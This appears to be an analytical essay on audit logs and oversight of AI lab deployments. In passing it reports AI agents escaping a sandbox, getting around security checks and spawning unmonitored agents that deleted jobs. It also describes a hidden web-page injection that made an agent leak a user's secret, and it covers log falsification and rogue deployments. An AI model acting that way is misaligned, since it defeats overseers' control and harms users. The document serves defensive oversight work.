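Outsiders usually learn of an internal deployment only if the lab tells them. In August 2026 Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, disclosed Model 2, which it uses internally and doesn't plan to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the company reviews models before using them internally. The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that this review is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions among key staff.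 Most or all of its evidence comes from older checkpoints. As a precaution, Anthropic first used Model 2 only in places with better controls.

An auditor could use a good log to check how well the test evidence applies to the deployed model. If the records of the evaluations, approval and deployment each included the hash of the checkpoint used, the auditor could see which tests were run on an older version and how much training followed.

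A log can also help auditors check deadlines. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* quotes a company rule that gives Anthropic 30 days to publish a discussion of the risks of a model in internal use, counting from when it determines that the rule covers the model. Outsiders can't see when Anthropic determined this, so they can't tell whether it met the deadline. If Anthropic had promptly logged both the first internal use and the determination, an auditor could check whether it met the deadline and ask about a long gap between the two events.

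### One set of weights, several configurations

A lab can turn the same weights into two products with different safeguards. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader classifiers (automated filters for dangerous requests and answers), and only invited organisations can use Mythos 5.

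The approval rule for Heron's log matched approvals to deployments by the hash of the weights. Applied to Anthropic's models, that rule would accept the approval for Fable 5 as permission to offer Mythos 5 to everyone. The log needs a hash of the whole configuration:

configuration = HASH(salt || weights || prompt || filters || routing || settings)

Each item in brackets after the salt is itself a hash. The approval rule then requires the approval and the deployment to have the same configuration hash. An edit like the one to Grok's prompt would produce a new hash with no matching approval, even though the weights were the same.

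Labs may change settings many times a day, and a committee can't approve every adjustment to the maximum length of an answer. A lab could instead put the settings in a small Merkle tree and require a new approval only when the prompt, the filters or the routing changes. An auditor could check those three without seeing the rest.

The serving software should calculate the hash from what it has loaded. A hash of a document describing the intended setup would not change if someone turned off a filter on the servers.

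### Anthropic's contractor platforms

Like other labs, Anthropic uses people outside the company to talk with its models and judge the answers. In May 2025 it first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, those classifiers blocked nothing on its human feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admitted that someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job with one.

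The cause was a single flag, an on-off setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It also turned off the record of the classifiers' warnings. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's statement that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", and ai.rud.is read the report the same way. These accounts leave it slightly unclear whether the classifiers ran without effect or didn't run at all. Either way, Anthropic still had the conversations, so it could search them later.

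It did so with another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the deliberate tests. They found a few conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably didn't raise the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about.

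Anthropic had presumably approved these models on the understanding that the classifiers would be running. The weights on the contractor platforms could have matched the approved hash, in which case an auditor who checked only the weights would have found nothing wrong.

A log of configuration changes might have missed the problem as well. The gap seems to have existed from the day the safeguards arrived, so there may have been no later change to log. A nightly list of every live configuration would have been more useful. One entry might have looked like this:

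```
source of requests:   human feedback platforms
people with access:   50,000
biology classifier:   off
reason:               internal-use flag
```

A program that compared this entry with the approval would have reported a mismatch on the first night, but only if somebody had included the platforms in the list. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, did not cover them as a source of risk, so the people responsible for that report would probably have left them out. (Anthropic has since raised February's rating for the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".) The serving system should therefore produce the list from the requests it receives.

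The number of people matters too, because "internal use" looks harmless without it. An auditor who had the number could compare it with the company's payroll and ask who these people were.

The lack of warnings was another clue. Sonnet 5's 1,197 transcripts average about 109 a month over the eleven months. The ordinary classifiers would have flagged a different number, but zero warnings from 12 million exchanges a month should look suspicious. To notice this, an auditor would need a regular count of exchanges and warnings for each platform, including the zeros, because a log that records only warnings looks the same whether a classifier found nothing or was off.

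A second incident on the same platforms would have been harder to catch this way. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives software access to models, and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which they could access without the biology classifiers for about two weeks. A list of configurations could have exposed the missing classifiers, but not the misuse of the key, which Anthropic learned of from an outside tip.

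Even a quick alert about the flag would not have turned the classifiers on. To keep the model from running without them, the serving system would have to reject any request that arrives under an unapproved configuration.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

iPhones, iPads and Macs run small AI models themselves and send harder requests to Apple's servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company intends to keep those requests private, even from its own administrators. A device won't send a request to a server unless a hash of the server's software is in a public log, much as browsers reject certificates that haven't been logged.

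1. Apple adds the hashes of all the code in a new server release to an append-only log.
2. It publishes the software within 90 days of the log entry, or once the relevant updates are available if that is sooner.
3. When a server starts, its hardware loads only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server. Nobody can add software while it is running. Apple also left out the remote shell, the tool administrators normally use to log in and type commands.
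4. A device that needs help gets a short list of available servers from a load balancer, a program that spreads requests across machines.
5. The device checks each server's hardware certificate and, by remote attestation, the hashes of its software.
6. If the hashes match a release in the log, the device encrypts the request's key so that the server can unlock it. It does this only for servers that match.

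A server running unlogged software might still receive a request but couldn't decrypt it. Apple also tries to stop an attacker from steering one person's requests to a compromised server. Requests don't identify the user to the load balancer, and a relay run by another company hides the device's IP address.

Outsiders can download a release, hash it and compare the result with the log. Apple's research tools make this easier. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reported that researchers could use a Mac to inspect the releases, start one in a simulated server and check that the log was consistent. Apple also pays rewards for finding important flaws.

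A log entry doesn't mean that anyone has examined the release. The device checks only that the release's hash is in the log, so users could rely on new software for up to 90 days before outsiders can inspect it. Apple publishes most of each release as compiled code, which is much harder to read than source code, and publishes source code only for some of the parts that matter most for security.

The log also doesn't record what the model does. The servers delete each request after answering it and have no general-purpose logging, so an auditor couldn't use them to investigate a harmful answer. Apple's list of what it publishes includes the operating system, applications and other executable code, but not model weights, training or safety tests.

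Some of the configuration is outside the server software, because each request from a device includes the prompt, the choice of model and settings for running it. If Apple changed the standing instructions that its phones send, the server log would presumably have no new entry. Apple also designs the devices, the servers and the chips in both, so its customers still depend on it to keep the check in place. Apple could weaken the check in a software update, though researchers might notice.

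An AI lab could adapt the design so that its app sends requests only to servers whose whole configuration has both a log entry and a signed approval from the safety committee. This would make it very hard to serve ordinary users with an unapproved configuration, but the app couldn't check whether the committee had reviewed the configuration properly.

### A log of everything that leaves a private AI service

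Apple's approach gives a provider little information for detecting abuse or finding out why something failed. AI agents create a further difficulty because they often have to send a user's information to other websites to complete a task. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues at the company Acompany propose a compromise in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026). Their prototype, CORDE, keeps user data inside protected hardware unless the software first "declares" it by logging the exact data, the recipient and the reason for sending it.

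In a demonstration with invented data, a user told an agent a secret and asked it not to pass the secret on. The user later asked for a café's opening hours. The web page the agent read contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent obeyed, then replied to the user with only the opening hours. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the declaration contained the outgoing message, so the user could see what had happened and ask for an investigation. A second agent then examined the conversation inside the protected hardware and reported the cause to the provider without revealing the secret.

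CORDE has two parts, each in its own trusted execution environment. The inference service runs the model and the agent, and the ledger service keeps the declarations. Before sending any data, the user's device uses attestation to check that the inference service is running the expected software and to identify which ledger it uses. Whenever the agent needs to send something out, the inference service submits a declaration to the ledger and sends the data only after the ledger confirms that it has saved the declaration.

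The ledger numbers each user's declarations from 1. When a user asks for them, the device sends a fresh random number, which the ledger signs along with the latest position, n, so that nobody can replay an old reply. The device then checks that every declaration from 1 to n is there. The attested software can't send data out without first making an entry, provided it has no flaw that lets data escape another way. Without that restriction, numbering couldn't reveal an event that nobody logged.

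A dishonest provider might run two ledgers that both pass attestation, log its disclosures in one and show users the other. To prevent this split view, each ledger creates its own signing key inside the protected hardware, and each copy of the inference service works with only one ledger key. The user's device checks for the same key before it sends data and again when it reads the declarations. Users don't need outside witnesses, but they have to trust the hardware maker.

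Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on 723 tasks that required an agent to use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Declarations increased the average task time by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched a declaration exactly. When the researchers deliberately made the ledger fail, the agent's outgoing requests stopped. One ledger could store about 880 declarations a second.

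CORDE relies on several assumptions. Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider won't declare data in scrambled form that only it can read, because the suspicious entry would remain for others to examine. An automated checker inspects part of the inference service's code, but users have to trust the program that runs the model, or someone who has reviewed it. If enough of the ledger's machines crash at once, users can no longer verify the old declarations, and they may be unable to tell an accident from a cover-up.

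| | Private Cloud Compute | CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In use on Apple devices | Prototype on Microsoft's cloud |
| What the log holds | Hashes of server software | Each piece of user data sent out, with recipient and reason |
| What refuses | The user's device, if the server's software isn't in the log | The user's device, if the software or ledger is wrong, and the inference service, if the ledger hasn't confirmed a declaration |
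| Who can read the log | Anyone | The user concerned, and the provider for data sent to it |

The two designs can be combined. Shiina and colleagues do not settle how users learn which software hashes to expect, but suggest a public log like Apple's. A lab could also apply CORDE's order of events to configuration changes. The serving software would log the hash of a new prompt or filter list and wait for confirmation before using it. To make an unlogged change, someone would have to alter the serving software, and users' devices would then not send it anything.

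### Who could refuse inside a lab?

No customer's device is involved when a lab uses a model only internally. Employees' laptops could run the same check as an iPhone, but the lab manages them, and many internal requests come from AI agents on the lab's own servers. The check also protects an iPhone owner's privacy, whereas an engineer with a deadline may see a refusal as an obstacle.

The most practical way to block unapproved versions is probably to control the keys to the weights. CORDE does something similar with saved conversations. It stores them encrypted, and the ledger releases the key only to an inference service that passes attestation and uses the same ledger. A lab could encrypt Heron's weights the same way and release the key only to a server whose configuration has an approval in the log. An engineer could not then start an unapproved version by copying a file.

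If the lab runs the key service, its management can still override it. To prevent that, an outside organisation would have to hold the key, or part of it, so that the lab couldn't decrypt the weights alone. A cloud provider or an auditor might do this, but it would need to respond at any hour, since a delay could stop the lab's work. Even then, the weights come from the lab's own training cluster, so the lab can keep an unencrypted copy from the start unless training also runs inside protected hardware.

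Anthropic has some of the necessary controls. According to ai.rud.is, two people must approve access to its weights, and machines run only programs on an approved list. These are two of ten controls in the risk report, and Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

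An incident in the risk report illustrates why it needs them. Anthropic wasn't monitoring how one employee used AI, and that employee gave an agent a loosely defined job on one of the company's most sensitive clusters. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and the monitoring didn't cover those agents either. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted many other jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It says newer controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

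Approval of a model would not have covered this setup, where the agents' permissions mattered more than the weights. An internal configuration entry should therefore list what an agent may do without asking and which machines it can reach. Anthropic's safety policy aims to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, a goal the company calls "eyes on everything". As of the August report, the company's monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use on the most sensitive clusters.

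Where monitoring exists, even a small sample can reveal an unapproved configuration that staff use heavily. Anthropic's monitor examines 0.2% of requests for some kinds of internal traffic. If each sampled request included its configuration hash, an unapproved configuration that handled 1,000 such requests would have an 86% chance of appearing in the sample, and one that handled 100 would have an 18% chance. Agents that run outside the monitored routes, as these did, would not appear at any sampling rate.

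## What can insiders with administrative rights still alter?

The people who install, repair and configure the systems that feed or store an audit log need powers that other employees lack. What one insider can alter depends on which of these systems they control. Suppose the lab that made Heron runs its own log server, and outside witnesses countersign a new tree head every hour. An auditor compares the log with the job scheduler's records every week and with the cloud bills every month.

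### From the engineer to the boardroom

An engineer who starts training jobs has little power over the log. She might run a job that produces no entry, describe a job wrongly or report one late, but she can't change an entry once it is on the server. The scheduler, which she doesn't control, keeps its own record of her jobs.

The administrator of the emitters, the software that creates log entries, could do the same for every job at once. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) tested this kind of falsification on AI agents. A program called a harness passes messages between an agent's model and its tools, and usually writes the record of what the agent did. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain, then made it omit a model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check all 28 times because the harness had hashed the false records as it wrote them.

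Comparing harness records with a second record, written by something other than the harness, exposed alterations much better than careful reading did. In a test with rules fixed in advance, Dai and colleagues compared harness records with a separate log of the traffic between harness and model. They detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. When three people read each record and voted, they spotted 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. An auditor of a lab therefore needs a record that the emitters' administrator doesn't control.

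The log server's administrator could refuse or delay entries, change recent ones, delete the log or restore an older copy. Witnesses limit this, but some logging systems don't have any. Beshane acknowledges that, without an outside witness, whoever holds his prototype's signing key could suppress records that aren't yet in a signed batch or keep two versions of the history.

The log's own signing key signs tree heads, so an insider who holds it could sign a second version of the log, but witnesses would refuse it. An insider with a safety committee member's key could forge an approval in that member's name, and witnesses would accept it as an ordinary new entry. The committee member is the person most likely to notice the forgery, provided the system notifies members of every approval in their names.

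The owner of the lab's cloud account can usually take over any other account in it. They could also delete the server, the backups and the keys together. The witnesses would notice when the next tree head failed to arrive, but they couldn't restore the entries because they hold only hashes.

Senior managers acting together could direct all these people to leave a project out of the log, or to describe it in the same misleading way. Hicks notes that when a log's cryptography is sound, the remaining threat comes from whoever controls what reaches it. He adds that if confidential details are removed before logging, an operator could abuse that step to hide other information. But managers can't secretly rewrite an entry that independent witnesses have already covered.

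| Role | Could omit, falsify or delay | Could delete or rewrite | What would reveal it | Who would see it, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who starts jobs | Entries about their own jobs | Nothing already logged | A scheduler record with no matching entry, or a different description | The auditor, within a week |
| Administrator of the emitters | Entries about any job | Nothing already logged | A mismatch with records that another team keeps | The auditor, within a week if such records exist |
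| Log server's administrator | Any entry, as it arrives | Entries since the last countersignature; older ones only with detection | A failed consistency proof, a missing tree head, or a receipt that doesn't match | Witnesses, within an hour; a receipt's holder, at their next check |
| Holder of a signing key | Tree heads or approvals, depending on the key | Nothing stored, without access to the server | Conflicting tree heads, or an approval that its supposed author disowns | Witnesses, at the next tree head; the author, when notified |
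| Owner of the cloud account | Anything the two administrators could | The whole log, its backups and the files it refers to | Missing tree heads, and the cloud provider's own records | Witnesses, within an hour; the auditor, once they compare what is left with outside copies |
| Senior management together | Any event, from the start and consistently | The same as the cloud account's owner | Staff, suppliers, or a count of chips | A regulator or the press, perhaps after years, or nobody |

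### The window before the next countersignature

Suppose an evaluation of a new Heron checkpoint goes badly one afternoon:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:50 | Entry 480 records that the safety committee rejected a release |
| 14:00 | Witnesses countersign a tree head covering entries 1 to 500 |
| 14:05 | Entry 501 records that the evaluation failed |
| 14:20 | The log server's administrator changes "failed" to "passed" in entry 501 and recalculates the root |
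| 15:00 | Witnesses receive the next tree head, with a valid proof that it extends the first 500 entries, and countersign it |

The witnesses' signatures now protect the false version of entry 501. If the administrator had changed entry 480 instead, the server couldn't have produced a valid consistency proof at 15:00. The witnesses would have refused to sign, and the auditor could have learned of the problem 40 minutes after the change.

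The administrator's 14:20 change would also be detectable if the evaluator had received a signed receipt for entry 501 at 14:05, because the altered entry wouldn't match the receipt. The auditor should treat a late tree head as an alarm, since an outage at 15:00 would otherwise give the administrator more time to alter entries.

Countersigning more often leaves fewer entries open to change but produces more alarms. The table is for a hypothetical lab that logs 1,000 entries a day, spread evenly, and whose witnesses each fail to answer one request in a thousand for innocent reasons.

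| Interval | Entries open to change just before countersigning | Innocent failures per witness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 42 | One every six weeks |
| 10 minutes | 7 | One a week |
| 1 minute | Usually 0 or 1 | Ten a week |
| 1 second | Almost always 0 | 86 a day |

The lab can ignore most of these failures if it needs signatures from only some of its witnesses. Computing time matters less. Beshane's prototype took about 0.1 milliseconds to build and sign a batch of 100 records and 97 milliseconds for 100,000. One-second intervals between tree heads are probably too short, since witnesses sometimes took about three seconds to accept a tree head in simulations by Meiklejohn and colleagues. Frequent tree heads also let witnesses see more precisely when the lab is busy.

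A one-minute interval between countersignatures seems sensible for routine entries. Before a release, the lab could wait for a countersignature on the approval, after which insiders could not alter that entry undetected. Shorter intervals help only against people who decide to change an entry after logging it.

### Fujitsu's access to the Post Office's accounts

Post Office branches in the UK began using an accounting system called Horizon in 2000. A company that later became part of Fujitsu built it, and Fujitsu ran it. The Post Office held subpostmasters, who ran the branches, responsible for shortfalls in their accounts. Many said Horizon had created the shortfalls, and they sued. Hicks links the system to one of the UK's biggest miscarriages of justice.

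In its December 2019 ruling on Horizon's reliability, the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete data in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent (Fraser, 2019, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*). A Fujitsu witness confirmed that an inserted transaction could look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

Fujitsu's design was supposed to prevent routine use of this power. Support staff were meant to have read-only access to the newer version's branch database. They were supposed to get a stronger role, called APPSUP, only temporarily and with the security team's permission. In practice, the whole support team had APPSUP for years. Experts for both sides agreed that anyone with the role could "pretty much do whatever they wanted".

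Before 2009, Fujitsu kept no logs of what its most privileged users did. From then until July 2015, the logs showed only when someone had signed in and out. The experts found even the later logs of little use. Staff also filled in forms for changes to branch data, but they completed a substantial share of them after the changes were made. In many cases, the person who requested a change was also meant to monitor it.

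The court therefore couldn't establish how often staff had altered accounts. The experts could show that staff used APPSUP 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or roughly once each working day. Fujitsu's witnesses said this was support work, which may be true, but they gave very little detail and the records were too poor to confirm it.

Outsiders had little chance of discovering the problem. The Post Office had to request audit data from Fujitsu, which had a scale of charges for it, and subpostmasters could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60. The accountants Ernst & Young reported weak controls in 2011, but Fujitsu didn't correct them promptly. One of Fujitsu's internal records about the excessive permissions, with entries from 2011 to 2015, contains the words "the customer is not aware of this problem or change".

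Many false shortfalls arose without an insider's involvement. Fraser accepted evidence that 22 bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) concluded that some employees of both companies had known that the version of Horizon introduced in 2010 could show false gains and losses.

A tamper-evident log could have exposed some of the insiders' changes. If each branch had printed the log's latest hash at closing time and kept the paper, the hash would no longer have matched the printout after a later edit. An inserted transaction would have been harder to catch, because it would have looked like any other new entry. Each branch would have needed to sign its own transactions with a key that Fujitsu couldn't access. Neither measure would have caught a bug that recorded the wrong amount.

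### Destroying the files behind an entry

An insider who can't rewrite the log may still be able to destroy the files its entries refer to. Heron's log could hold the score of 14% and a hash of the test transcripts. If an administrator deleted the transcripts, every inclusion and consistency proof would still succeed. The hash would show that the transcripts had existed when the lab logged them, but not whether the answers in them justified a score of 14% or 34%. It would at least expose a forged replacement.

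Auditors who ask for a file only after an accident may find that it disappeared months earlier. They would be more likely to discover a loss while backups still exist if they requested a few random files every month and checked them against the logged hashes. They should also check that the lab can decrypt the files, because losing one key can make thousands of files unreadable.

### Microsoft's missing security logs

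Records can also disappear without anyone meaning to destroy them. In September 2024 Microsoft lost some of the security logs that its cloud customers use to look for intruders. According to the company's preliminary review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, engineers had released a fix for a fault in the log collection service, and the fix triggered a bug in an internal monitoring agent, a program that uploads log data. Some copies of the agent malfunctioned from late on 2 September.

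Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September but took another two weeks to introduce a workaround. Restarting the agents or servers periodically was only partly effective, and Microsoft couldn't recover some of the data. The affected records included sign-ins to Microsoft Entra, which manages users' identities, and the history of signatures made with Azure Trusted Signing. An auditor investigating a stolen password or key would want records like these.

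According to Business Insider, Microsoft told customers that the gap ran from 2 to 19 September and was unrelated to a security compromise. The services kept running, so no outage alerted customers to the gap. John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had reversed a service change and informed everyone affected.

A hash chain built after the upload would not have revealed that events were missing. To expose such a gap, each machine would have to number its events before sending them and regularly report its latest number. An auditor could then see that a server had produced 9,000 events but the log had received only 7,000.

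Smaller systems lose records too. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested an audit log that several programs wrote to at once. The log silently lost about 10% of records with two programs writing and 31% with eight. Making the programs take turns and forcing each record onto the disk reduced the loss to zero, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, omitted some of the model's attempted actions from its records in 19 of 28 runs, even though no one had interfered with it.

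Auditors shouldn't treat every gap in a log as proof of wrongdoing. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a company that says a person approves every external email its agent sends with an attachment. If the company has lost the approval records for one hour, an auditor can't tell whether an email sent in that hour was approved. Zhao recommends leaving that question undecided and reporting the lost records as a separate failing.

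This is fair to someone whose disk has failed, but it could reward someone who destroys evidence of a violation. A lab could reduce that incentive by deciding in advance which records it must never lose and treating any loss of them as a serious incident, whatever the cause.

### Safeguards and the collusion that defeats them

**Separation of duties** means that nobody can both propose and approve a sensitive action. Jing notes that it began in accounting and that NIST, the US standards agency, lists it in its catalogue of security controls. In a lab, the engineers who start jobs wouldn't control the emitters, and the emitters' administrator would have no account on the log server. An engineer and an emitter administrator could still defeat this separation by working together, and so could a manager with authority over both. The owner of the cloud account might not need an accomplice if that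 account can grant itself every role. Horizon's controls show that a lab has to check who actually holds each permission, since the written rules may be out of date.

**Keys in dedicated hardware** are harder to steal. A hardware security module is a device that makes signatures without releasing the private key, so the key's holder can't copy it and keep signing after leaving the company. But an ordinary module signs whatever an authorised person submits, so a log server administrator with permission to use it could get a false tree head signed. Requiring a second person to approve each use would help unless the two colluded, but it would be impractical for hourly tree heads. A lab could instead program the module to sign only a tree head that extends the previous one.

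**Write-once storage** prevents data from being changed or deleted until a set date. It constrains the log server's administrator and, if nobody in the lab can shorten the period, the owner of the cloud account. It also protects transcripts and other files the log refers to. But someone could show the auditor a different store unless an outsider held a hash of the original. An insider and the storage provider could also defeat the protection by working together. The lab should find out what happens to the data if it closes the account or stops paying.

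**Independent custody** gives another organisation copies of the entries and files. It protects them from the log server's administrator, the cloud account's owner and, to a large extent, senior management. Hicks argues that logs need to be stored independently of the system they describe, because people may need them after the system or its operator has gone. Management could defeat this protection by colluding with the custodian, or by choosing one that deletes files whenever the lab asks. Transcripts are usually small enough to copy, but a model's weights are much larger and among the lab's most valuable secrets. The lab might therefore give one organisation an encrypted copy of the weights and another the key, although losing either would make the other useless.

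Outside witnesses keep the log server's administrator, the holder of the log's key and senior management from rewriting the parts of the log that the witnesses have already covered, but not from making other changes. To defeat the witnesses, the lab would need enough dishonest ones to support two versions of the log.

Even with all five, the lab's managers could leave a secret project out of the log from the beginning, and only evidence they don't control would reveal it.

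### AI agents with administrative rights

AI agents now do some of the work of engineers and administrators, often with the same permissions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with an internal model trained to work alone for long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to isolate it from the outside world, and posted the results publicly.

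In another case, the model got around a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI says each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome. It paused internal access and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence and can stop the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. As of 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

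In one of the minor incidents OpenAI described, an agent responded to frozen programs by issuing a command to end every process it had permission to end. The command timed out, and none of the incidents involved altering an audit log. But if the log's emitter had been running under the agent's account, the same command could have stopped the logging, even if the agent didn't intend to hide anything. An emitter should therefore run under an account that the agent can't control.

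Telling a model to ask before doing anything dangerous is weak protection. Jing gave three models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that instruction and asked them to rule on proposed actions. They permitted 78% of the dangerous ones. This figure counts a request for confirmation as permission because it assumes that an agent working alone would confirm its own request. That may be too harsh where a person answers, but separation of duties for agents has a similar weakness, since it fails if agents can approve one another's requests. An agent that starts training runs and an agent that approves them would need a person or a fixed program between them.

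Jing also built a system that checks each action outside the model. Of 117 attempts to slip a dangerous command past the checks, 98% succeeded with no protection and 8% succeeded with the full system. The full system also refused 11% of harmless tasks. Much of the improvement came from the operating system's sandbox. The system ties each approval to the exact contents of the file the agent will run, and each approval works only once. Before Jing added the check on the contents, two of seven attempts to change an approved file led to the deletion of a decoy file. Afterwards, none of the seven ran.

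These results assume that the agent can't modify the checking program, its rules or the log. They are little evidence about an agent that administers the log server, so a lab that gives an agent that job would rely mainly on outside witnesses. A fast agent could also do a lot in the hour between countersignatures.

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate component that holds an agent's login credentials and signs its requests to outside services. The component records every request it signs or refuses, using a key the agent doesn't have. Each signed request also carries the latest hash of the record, so every service the agent contacts receives the hash without waiting for an hourly tree head.

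The component can't observe actions that need no credentials, such as editing a local file. The agent's own software can report those actions, and the log labels the reports with their source. An administrator could switch the component off, but it regularly sends a signed signal, so others could use the gap in signals to prove the interruption.

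## What do outside reviewers get today, and what does the law require?

Outside reviewers of AI labs currently work from documents, answers and interviews that the labs provide. Much of what the public knows about this work comes from METR, the nonprofit that tested OpenAI's monitoring in 2026. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR has not meant to claim that it has audited anything or that it provides meaningful oversight.

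### METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail. The team received both the full and redacted versions, along with a critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

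METR's conclusions also depended on facts about how Anthropic had trained the models. METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted to make. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen internally.

To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't read them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist.

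METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

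Anthropic seems not to have known the answer when it filled in the form, and nothing in METR's account suggests that it meant to mislead anyone. If Anthropic had kept a log entry for each reinforcement learning run, with a hash of the run's reward settings, its staff could have looked up the answer, and METR could have checked it by opening a few entries at random.

METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, a measure of training scale that accounts for better algorithms. Anthropic used these estimates to help rule out a dramatic jump in ability between models. Anthropic also assured METR that nobody had reported a sabotage-related breach of the company's safety policy.

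METR didn't list a tamper-evident log among the evidence it received, or mention one in its summaries of later exercises. It did recommend that Anthropic put more effort into documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers, because a statement that the company had found nothing worrying is less reliable if the company didn't track incidents well.

### Later reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR also received an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence didn't depend on Anthropic's records.

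Another review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, covered Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR said the claim relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a survey of how staff used the model. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarizing the survey. METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

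A tamper-evident log of the summary alone would have preserved the miscount. With a salted commitment to each response, reviewers could have counted the answers themselves and confirmed that nobody had changed them since the survey closed.

Access hasn't always increased from one review to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

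### The 2026 report on four companies

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint exercise, which METR wrote up in May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that AI agents at these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concludes that the agents couldn't have made those deployments very hard to stop.

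This conclusion assumes that the companies shared their strongest models. METR's summary doesn't describe any independent search for a stronger one, so the assumption appears to be based only on what the companies said. A company that held back a better model would have made its agents look less dangerous than they were. With a log of training runs and internal deployments, METR could have asked about any later or larger model in the log. This would have caught a careless omission, but not a model that the company had also kept out of the log.

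The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They could still redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

Any company could also withdraw silently before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question.

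### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

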